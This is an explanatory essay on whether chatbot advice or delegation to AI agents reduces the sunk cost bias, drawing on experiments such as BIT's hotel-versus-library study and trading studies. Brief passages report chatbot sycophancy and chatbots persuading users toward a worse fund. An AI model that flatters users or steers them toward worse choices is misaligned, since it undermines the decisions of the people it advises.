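Someone who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the whole decision, unlike an auction bidder who delegates part of it to a bidding program, and may be swayed by past spending even after reading a sensible answer. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, ran an online experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US to test whether such advice helps. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the experiment.

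### A paid hotel room and a better library

Participants imagined that they were volunteers running a local club and had used its funds to book a hotel conference room for the annual meeting. Half had paid the full $300, and the other half had paid a $30 deposit and owed another $270 on the day. Neither payment was refundable. The local library then offered its new meeting space for free, with better facilities and more convenient parking than the hotel. Both rooms were large enough and took the same time to set up.

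BIT assigned participants at random to four groups. Three of them had access to Pip, a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- **No AI:** participants answered without help.
- **Optional chat:** they could ask Pip up to ten questions, or ignore it.
- **Required chat:** they had to send Pip at least one message before answering.
- **Reflective chat:** they also had to send a message, but Pip's instructions were to ask open-ended questions instead of giving answers.

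For the optional and required chats, Pip's instructions contained the scenario and allowed it to give its best guess, but did not mention sunk costs. Pip still stressed that the library was the better choice whatever the club had spent.

These are the shares of each group that chose the hotel, calculated from BIT's regression results:

| Group | After paying $30 | After paying $300 | Gap (points) |
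|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6% | 52.0% | 29.4 |
| Optional chat | 24.3% | 46.9% | 22.6 |
| Required chat | 16.1% | 32.4% | 16.2 |
| Reflective chat | 29.5% | 53.1% | 23.6 |

The required chat cut the gap from 29 to 16 points. Given the standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be between 5 and 21 points. The reductions in the optional and reflective groups were not statistically significant.

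That doesn't prove that a required chat works better than an optional one. The gaps in those two groups differ by about 6 points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance could explain the difference. Also, some people in the optional group may have ignored Pip. If half of them did, a 13-point reduction among the others would produce roughly the 7 points that BIT found.

The reflective chat may even have done harm. The gap was smaller in the reflective-chat group than in the no-AI group only because more people in the chat group chose the hotel after the small payment, when it was clearly the worse option. After the large payment, the chat made almost no difference to how many people chose the hotel.

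### The $270 still to pay

The two versions of the scenario differ in future costs as well as past ones. After the $300 payment, neither room costs anything more. After the $30 deposit, the hotel costs another $270 and the library is still free.

Suppose a person values using the hotel h dollars more than using the library. If they ignore sunk costs, they choose the hotel after the large payment if h is above 0, but after the small one only if h is above 270. For a volunteer who has already told the members to come to the hotel, h might be 100. That volunteer would choose the hotel after the large payment and the library after the small one, without any sunk cost effect.

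The 29-point gap therefore combines the sunk cost effect with a sensible response to the $270. The sensible part may be small, because the scenario makes the library sound better in every way. Participants also weren't told that cancelling would avoid the $270, so some may have thought the club owed it either way.

A cleaner version would leave neither club with anything more to pay. One would have paid the normal price of $300, and the other would have paid $30 for the same room in a one-day sale. Any difference in the advice would then come from the past payment, as with the randomly discounted theatre tickets.

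But the evidence that Pip helped doesn't depend on the gap. Among people who had paid $300, the required chat lowered the share choosing the hotel from 52% to 32%. This was an improvement whatever had attracted them to the hotel, because the library was better and neither room would cost any more. The share also fell by 6.5 percentage points among people who had paid $30, which suggests that part of Pip's effect was to push people toward the library regardless of what they had paid. However, the odds of choosing the hotel fell by about a third after the $30 payment and by more than half after the $300 payment, so the advice seems to have had more influence on people who had spent more.

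### People who left before the end

The median participant in the required chat took almost 10 minutes to finish the survey, compared with 6 minutes without AI. Completion was 94% in the no-AI group, 83% with the optional chat, 70% with the required chat and 65% with the reflective chat. Compared with those who left, people who finished were younger on average, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-average income.

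Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but not necessarily after so many people have left one of them. BIT found that, under worst-case assumptions about these dropouts, the sunk cost result could shrink substantially or even reverse.

A rough calculation shows how dropout could distort the comparison. About a quarter of the people who finished without AI would presumably have left if they had been required to chat. Suppose that all of them chose the hotel if they had paid $300 for it and the library if they had paid $30. Without them, about 35% of the no-AI group would have chosen the hotel after paying $300 and about 30% after paying $30, a gap of 5 points. The gap was 16 points among people required to chat, so the chat would appear to have made the bias worse.

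The people who left are unlikely to fit that pattern so perfectly. BIT's other analysis is more reassuring. It includes everyone who answered the hotel question (4,412 people), even those who left the survey later and the fastest 5%, whom BIT dropped from the main analysis. The gap still fell by about half, from 27 to 14 points. This analysis can't include people who left before reaching the question.

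### No benefit without the chatbot

Later in the survey, BIT removed the chatbot and asked participants to imagine that they had planned to see a new film at the cinema but found that its reviews were very bad. BIT told those who had paid $300 for the hotel that they had already bought a non-refundable $20 ticket, and those who had paid $30 that they had not yet bought one. Everyone rated how likely they were to go, from "not at all" to "very much".

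The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the four groups, so BIT found no evidence that the advice improved later choices. But the cinema question is a poor test of learning, because people without a ticket would have to pay $20 to see the film. Someone who thinks the film is worth $5 should go if they already have a ticket and stay at home if they don't. So there would have been a gap between people with and without a ticket even if participants had learned to ignore sunk costs completely.

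A better follow-up would give everyone a non-refundable ticket and vary only what they had paid for it. It could also compare kinds of advice, since a recommendation to use the library can answer the hotel question without teaching people a rule for similar decisions. Herrmann and colleagues cite a four-step method by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff that begins by warning people that they may be biased and then describes the bias. A chatbot could do both before recommending anything, and the follow-up would test whether the effect of the explanation lasted longer than the effect of the advice.

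The hotel and cinema choices were also hypothetical, and BIT regards such answers as a likely upper bound on what people would really do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested advice with real money. Participants talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody, then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions. However, there is no correct amount to give to charity, so an adviser had no clear mistake to point out.

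### Correcting a choice and taking it over

Advice can correct a person's choice, but the person still decides. After the required chat, almost a third of the people who had paid $300 still chose the hotel. If Pip had made the bookings and followed its own advice, it would not have booked the hotel for any of them.

People who let the AI take over also accept its mistakes. In another of BIT's questions, participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive bundle that included the print edition. Some also saw a third option, print alone for the same price as the bundle. Adding it reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription by 10 percentage points among participants without AI and by 30 points among those required to chat with the AI. BIT found Pip's advice incoherent because it warned that the third option pushed people toward the bundle and then recommended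 the bundle.

Two share-trading experiments with real payouts help to compare correction with takeover. They measure the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. It resembles the sunk cost effect because a price paid in the past influences a present choice. But the two effects differ, since investors may keep a falling share because they expect it to recover.

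The tendency to sell winning investments and keep losing ones is usually measured as the proportion of available gains an investor sells minus the proportion of available losses. In *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2023), 195 participants traded six assets in a simulated market, and about half could ask an automated adviser what to buy and sell. The adviser predates today's language models and followed a fixed rule. Participants with the adviser sold 23% of their available losses and scored −0.07 on the measure, while those without it sold 14% and scored 0.06. The profit-maximising strategy would have averaged −0.45, so the advice moved people about a quarter of the way towards it.

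About a fifth of the participants who could ask for advice never did. In a second experiment, Back and colleagues found that people asked less often, and traded worse, when the adviser had a name and chatted in ordinary language. The difference disappeared when the advice arrived automatically. This fits BIT's stronger result for the required chat, although its required and optional chats did not differ significantly.

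Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, tested takeover directly. Students at the University of Pisa traded three artificial shares over three weeks. Some traded alone in the first week, while for others an algorithm made the decisions in every second trading period. The most effective version bought shares that were probably on an upward trend and sold the rest. Some participants could override it and others could not:

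| Who traded in the first week | Disposition score |
|---|---|
| The participant alone | 0.088 |
| The algorithm, with overriding allowed | −0.217 |
| The algorithm, without overriding | −0.409 |

A perfect trader would have scored about −0.5 in this market. When participants could override the algorithm, they did so for 21.9% of its decisions, and the improvement was about 40% smaller than when they could not.

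Yet people liked being able to override it. Only 36.7% of all participants chose to keep an algorithm for the third week. Among those who had used one in the second week, the share was about 11 percentage points higher if they could override it. The people most prone to the disposition effect were also less likely to keep the algorithm, although they stood to gain the most. The design that removes the most bias may therefore help fewer people than a weaker one that they are willing to use.

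People who override an AI can be pulling back from an investment rather than persisting with a bad one. For *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control*, Kockum (2025) interviewed 22 project managers who had used AI to warn them of trouble. Kockum proposes a "Wait Effect" to explain why managers escalate their commitment and an "Override AI bias" to explain why they pull back. Interviews can suggest these patterns but can't measure how often each occurs.

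### Advice to carry on

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot encourages people to put more money into a failing project. This is plausible, because AI advice can lead people to choose the worse option. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. A software supplier's chatbot might be similarly effective at persuading a customer to continue a failing project.

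A chatbot with nothing to sell could still encourage persistence through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view. Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. These findings concern persistence in a position rather than in an investment.

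The results of the broadest test so far are less worrying. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, none of them about sunk costs. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but people with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than after deciding alone. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not leave the two sides further apart than deciding alone did.

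Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result mainly to useful information in the advice, which people could take in while allowing for the flattery. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

The result doesn't guarantee better decisions about failing projects. Two groups can move closer together because people who want to continue become more willing to stop, or because people who rightly want to stop become less sure. Advice can also be too cautious to change much, as o4-mini's was when Barkett and colleagues used it as an adviser.

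*Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* (Aamodt and colleagues, 2025) is a registered trial that may provide more evidence on losing investments. It uses much the same trading game as Back and colleagues, with 294 investors split equally into three groups. One group has no AI, another can ask ChatGPT anything, and the third uses ChatGPT with pre-filled prompts that explain the game and each new situation. The registry entry gives no results. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 in the disposition score, roughly the size of the improvement that the older adviser produced.

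## When one party has paid and another decides

Advice leaves the decision with the person who has already paid, whereas a common remedy for escalation gives the next decision to somebody new, who has no earlier choice to defend. The remedy works only if past spending doesn't influence the new decision-maker, and in people it often still does to some extent. An AI agent seems well suited to the role because it has never spent money of its own, but it too would have to ignore what others have spent.

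### Honouring somebody else's costs

Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants to test whether people honour costs that someone else has borne. The Association for Psychological Science describes several of the scenarios in *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*. In one, participants imagined being full after a few bites of a rich slice of cheesecake at a potluck dinner. The cake was worth $50, and either they or a friend had bought it, on sale nearby for $15 or at a bakery 45 minutes away for $60. Across this and three similar scenarios, participants chose the less enjoyable option, such as finishing the cake, more often when it had cost more, whether they or the friend had paid.

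In another scenario, participants held tickets to Cancun and Montreal for the same weekend. They chose a trip and then said which they would prefer if no money had been spent. They were more likely to take the trip they liked less when it had cost more, even if friends had bought the tickets. Asking for the preference separately improves on Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip question, where students may have read the higher price as a sign of the better trip. But because participants chose first, some may have adjusted their stated preference to match their choice, which would hide part of the effect.

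The effect was no weaker when the buyer was a stranger, and it did not depend on whether the buyer would see the choice, so politeness probably doesn't explain it. Politeness would also not be a fallacy, because leaving a friend's expensive cake might hurt the friend's feelings, which is a future consequence. Self-justification can't explain the effect either, because the participants had not made the purchase. An overextended rule against waste fits better, because such a rule applies no matter whose money was spent.

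All of these were written scenarios. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* points out that earlier research had not tested the interpersonal effect with real behaviour.

### Taking the first decider's side

Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, studied when a new decision-maker continues the previous one's course. They used a version of Staw's investment task in which an earlier participant, "BG", had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. Fifty-five students took over and divided another $10 million between that division and its rival. Half first imagined what BG had thought and felt when he made his choice, and the other half were told to stay objective.

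A later experiment used 33 economics students, who knew nothing about the earlier participant. Before the investment task, they wrote about a time when they had worked either with others or alone. These are the average sums that went to the failing division, in millions of dollars:

| Experiment | Connected to others | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining BG's point of view, or staying objective | 5.29 | 3.87 |
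| Writing about working with others, or alone | 5.45 | 3.33 |

The samples are small and the estimates are imprecise. In the first experiment, the true difference could plausibly be anything from $0.1 million to $2.8 million. The connected students also gave the failing division only slightly more than half of the money, so they are better described as continuing to fund it than as escalating their commitment.

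In a third experiment, 54 students reviewed a poorly performing employee whom someone else had hired. Those who had imagined a day in the hiring manager's life gave the employee more generous pay rises and holidays. Gunia and colleagues also found escalation in an auction, where escalating cost participants money.

None of the investment or hiring comparisons varied the size of the past investment, so they concern escalation rather than the sunk cost effect. They suggest that a handover protects best against escalation when the new decider stays distant from the old one. A prompt that tells an AI agent to "think like the founder" may remove some of that distance. It is not known whether such a prompt makes an agent less willing to stop, but this is worth testing because o4-mini was generous toward its own division when it played an executive.

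### Shares, funds and somebody to blame

Evidence from delegated investing involves real money, but it measures the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long. This overlaps only partly with the sunk cost effect. Suppose an investor bought a share for $100 and it now trades at $70. She can recover the $70 by selling, so only the missing $30 is sunk. Taxes aside, she should sell if the $70 has better prospects elsewhere. If she keeps the share only to avoid accepting the $30 loss, she is honouring a sunk cost. However, keeping a share requires no new money, and selling a winner too early involves no loss to honour.

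Chang, Solomon and Westerfield (2013), in *Looking for Someone to Blame*, a working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2016, used records of 128,829 accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. They looked at months in which an investor sold something, and calculated the chance that the investor sold any given holding:

| Holding | Chance of selling if at a loss | Chance of selling if at a gain |
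|---|---|---|
| Individual stocks | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Equity mutual funds | 32.5% | 25.9% |

Investors sold winning stocks and winning funds at about the same rate. They were reluctant to sell losing stocks they had picked themselves, but eager to sell losing funds, where a manager had picked the stocks. Investors who held stocks and funds at the same time showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. Index funds, whose managers make few choices, showed almost no gap.

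Chang and colleagues think this happens because investors can blame a fund's manager for its losses. Selling a losing stock means admitting their own mistake, whereas selling a losing fund lets them blame the manager. A simpler explanation is that poor returns reveal an unskilled manager, which would make selling sensible. To distinguish between these explanations, they had 520 finance students trade stocks or funds with imaginary money for 12 weeks, for part of their course grade.

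Some students saw the reasons they had given for each purchase whenever they considered selling. Stock traders without this reminder were 3.5 percentage points less likely to sell winners than losers, while those with it were 12.2 points more likely to sell winners. Among fund traders, the reminder instead widened the gap in favour of selling losers from 4.8 to 25.9 points. Replacing "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire", and adding a link to the manager's biography, widened the same gap from 5.9 to 27.0 points. Neither change gave students new information about a manager's skill, and in a closing survey they did not report learning more about it. This supports blame as at least part of the explanation.

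Delegation therefore reversed the effect of the purchase price on these investors rather than removing it. The parallel with an AI agent is also limited in an important way, because selling a fund gets rid of the manager and the investment together, whereas a company that blames its agent can replace the agent and keep the project. In that case, blame might even help a failing project survive.

When the delegate inherits the losses, the situation is closer to a handover. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that new fund managers tend to sell the losing stocks they inherit, while managers generally hold on to losing stocks they chose themselves. This is the best evidence that changing the decision-maker can reduce the influence of sunk costs when real money is at stake. Part of the reason may be that new managers want to distinguish themselves from their predecessors, which an AI agent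 might not want to do.

### An order to sell and a reminder to sell

An investor can also delegate to a rule. A stop-loss order sells a share automatically when its price falls to a chosen level, and a take-gain order does so when the price rises to one. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, tested these orders with 72 participants at the University of Konstanz. Each participant traded six assets whose prices rose by 6% or fell by 5% every round. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, unknown to participants, so an asset that had fallen a lot was probably a bad one to keep.

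One group traded by hand. Another set limits at which the computer would sell for them. A third set the same kind of limits, but when a price reached one, the computer only told them so and left the sale to them. The table gives the average share of available gains and losses that each group sold:

| Group | Gains sold | Losses sold | Disposition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 14.1% | 5.9% | 0.082 |
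| Automatic sale at the limit | 14.6% | 25.2% | −0.106 |
| Reminder at the limit | 13.8% | 5.0% | 0.088 |

Automatic sale quadrupled the share of losses that people sold and barely changed the share of gains. The reminder had no effect, as people who had made a plan and were told when to act on it still didn't, much as bidders in the escalating auctions ignored the limits they had set themselves. The reminder group took part in a separate session, so that comparison is slightly less reliable than the one for automatic sale.

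The commitment was surprisingly weak. Participants could change their limits in any round and could buy an asset back at the same price immediately after the computer sold it, and 7 of the 22 in the main analysis set no limits at all. Making the sale go ahead unless someone intervened apparently helped. But the orders did not significantly raise earnings, and the best simple strategy would have scored about −0.6 or lower, so most of the possible improvement was not achieved.

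A stop-loss order triggers a sale when the price falls to a set level, regardless of the investor's reluctance or any good news. An AI agent that decides for itself has discretion, and past prices may affect its decisions too. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports a disposition effect in language-model agents that traded an asset whose fundamental value was constant and publicly known. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the agents' own forecasts, so expecting a recovery does not fully explain it. An investor who replaced a stop-loss order with such an agent could bring back the problem the order had solved.

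The timing of a fixed rule also matters. Participants in the study by Fischbacher and colleagues first set their limits when they bought an asset, before they had lost anything. Someone who writes a stopping rule after spending most of a budget can build the sunk-cost bias into it, and the program will then apply the biased rule.

### What people expect of a machine

An owner who believes that machines ignore sunk costs may see no need for safeguards. Howard, Sehl and colleagues examined such beliefs in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* (2024). In their story, Pax has collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy to get and one hard, and can keep only one. Participants predicted which rock Pax would keep if Pax were an adult, a child, a baby, an elephant, a raccoon, a chicken or a robot. Keeping the hard-to-get rock counted as showing the sunk cost effect.

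In the first experiment, with 90 participants, people expected the sunk cost effect in adults, children and robots, but not in babies or animals. In the second, with 220, they no longer expected it in robots. Further experiments with different designs gave equally inconsistent results. In one, participants thought robots would be as prone to the effect as adults, and in another they thought robots would be less prone to it than chickens.

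People's predictions correlated most with whether they thought an agent could see actions as wasteful (0.46 in the first experiment) or regrettable (0.44), and less with whether they thought it could feel frustration (0.32). Yet participants in that experiment expected the sunk cost effect in robots while strongly denying that robots feel regret. They seem to have thought that recognising waste was enough to produce it, which is close to Arkes and Ayton's explanation of the bias in people.

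This evidence doesn't show how language models behave, and choosing between two rocks is unlike continuing a project. But the evidence does suggest that owners will disagree about what to expect from an AI delegate, and that some will assume it shares their dislike of waste.

Owners may also want a delegate to continue. In Umphres's experiments, people preferred decision makers who carried on after an investment, even when real money was at stake. Those decision makers were human, but an owner who judged AI agents by the same standard would prefer one that carried on to one that correctly stopped.

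### Four routes through one budget

A past investment can still distort a delegated decision through the owner's instructions, the record of past work, the agent's own spending, or the owner's later choice to override a decision to stop or renew the budget.

A museum has a budget of $100,000 for an audio-guide app. Its staff have spent $60,000, none of it recoverable, and the director gives the remaining $40,000 to an AI agent. Success would be worth $80,000 and has a 60% chance, so finishing is worth 0.6 × 80 − 40 = $8,000 (in thousands: 48 − 40 = 8), and the agent is right to begin. After it has spent $20,000, a test shows that the app can't reliably locate visitors inside the building. The chance of success falls to 20%. Spending the last $20,000 is now worth

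0.2 × $80,000 − $20,000 = −$4,000

and the agent should stop and return the money.

**The owner's instructions.** The director wrote: "We have put $60,000 into this app and can't let that go to waste. Get it finished." An agent that obeys will spend the last $20,000 even if it has no bias of its own. A director who had spent only $6,000 on the same half-finished app might have written "see whether this is worth finishing". Agents do respond to goals in their instructions; for example, agents playing slot machines went bankrupt more often when told to set a target. But merely mentioning past spending had no effect on gpt-oss-120B in Bose's scenarios. No study appears to have tested whether people who have spent more write different instructions for an agent.

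**The record of past work.** Suppose the instructions are neutral, but the agent also receives the staff's work log, full of attempts to make indoor location work. It may keep trying similar approaches when it could drop the feature or the project. Records of dead ends made most search agents slower to change direction, whether the work was labeled as their own or inherited. But such a record may mislead an agent regardless of how much was spent on the work.

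**The agent's own spending.** An agent with neutral instructions and no log has still spent $20,000 itself. If it would stop after spending $2,000 but continues after spending $20,000, and the work done and the $20,000 still to pay are the same in both cases, its own spending is the cause. The nearest evidence is the disposition effect in *Dissecting AI Trading*, where the agents' own purchase prices influenced their later sales. Task agents also recognised failure late, but poor forecasting can cause that too.

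**The owner's later choice.** The agent stops and returns $20,000. The director, who has now seen $80,000 go into the app, tells it to carry on or gives the money to another agent. The evidence from people is strongest for this case. Investors who could override a trading algorithm did so and lost part of its benefit, and Fischbacher and colleagues found that automatic sales worked but reminders did not. However, people who had left their auction bidding to a program were less prone to the sunk cost effect in their own next decision. People may find it easier to accept a stop when they have done less of the work.

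| Route | What the evidence shows | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's instructions | Goals in a prompt change how long agents continue | Whether larger past spending changes what owners write |
| Record of past work | Dead-end records slow most search agents | Whether the cost stated in a record matters |
| Agent's own spending | Trading agents show a disposition effect | Whether the amount spent matters when prospects are equal |
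| Owner's later choice | People override algorithms and ignore reminders to sell | Whether owners override a language-model agent more after spending more |

Each route needs a different remedy. A better model does little if a director insists on finishing, and even a carefully neutral prompt won't prevent the director from overriding a decision to stop. Replacing the work log with a short statement of what exists, what remains to be done and what that will cost would address the second route, though the agent might lose useful warnings about methods that had already failed.

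### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have asked people to hand a part-spent budget to a language-model agent and then measured whether the past spending affected the outcome. Related studies do not vary past spending. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again after an agent has failed them, which is relevant to whether they would renew a project. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) records when users carry out an operation themselves and when they leave it to an agent. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and someone else and could involve ChatGPT in the transfer. About 35% did so, and they gave significantly less. This suggests that delegation can make a selfish choice easier. It might also make abandoning a project easier, if the owner can leave the unpleasant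 part to the agent, but that is a guess.

In a direct test, researchers could give every participant the same half-finished museum app and randomly tell each one that it had cost either $60,000 or, because of a supplier's one-day sale, $6,000. One group would write instructions for an agent, see its decision and then accept or override it. A comparison group would decide alone.

The researcher would have to follow the money to the end, because an unbiased agent does not guarantee an unbiased result. Suppose the agent continues 10% of the time whatever the app has cost, and that owners override 30% of its stops after the large investment but 10% after the small one. The shares of projects that continue are then

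- after $60,000: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%
- after $6,000: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%

That is a sunk cost effect of 18 percentage points, and all of it comes from the owners. If people deciding alone showed a 30-point effect, delegation would have reduced the bias by 12 points.

To trace the other routes, the researcher could give some agents instructions from owners who had paid $60,000 but a work log that put the cost at $6,000, and give other agents the reverse. If agents continued more often with instructions from the $60,000 owners, whatever the log showed, the owners' words would be passing on the bias. If agents continued more often when the log showed $60,000, the agents themselves would be responding to the sunk cost.
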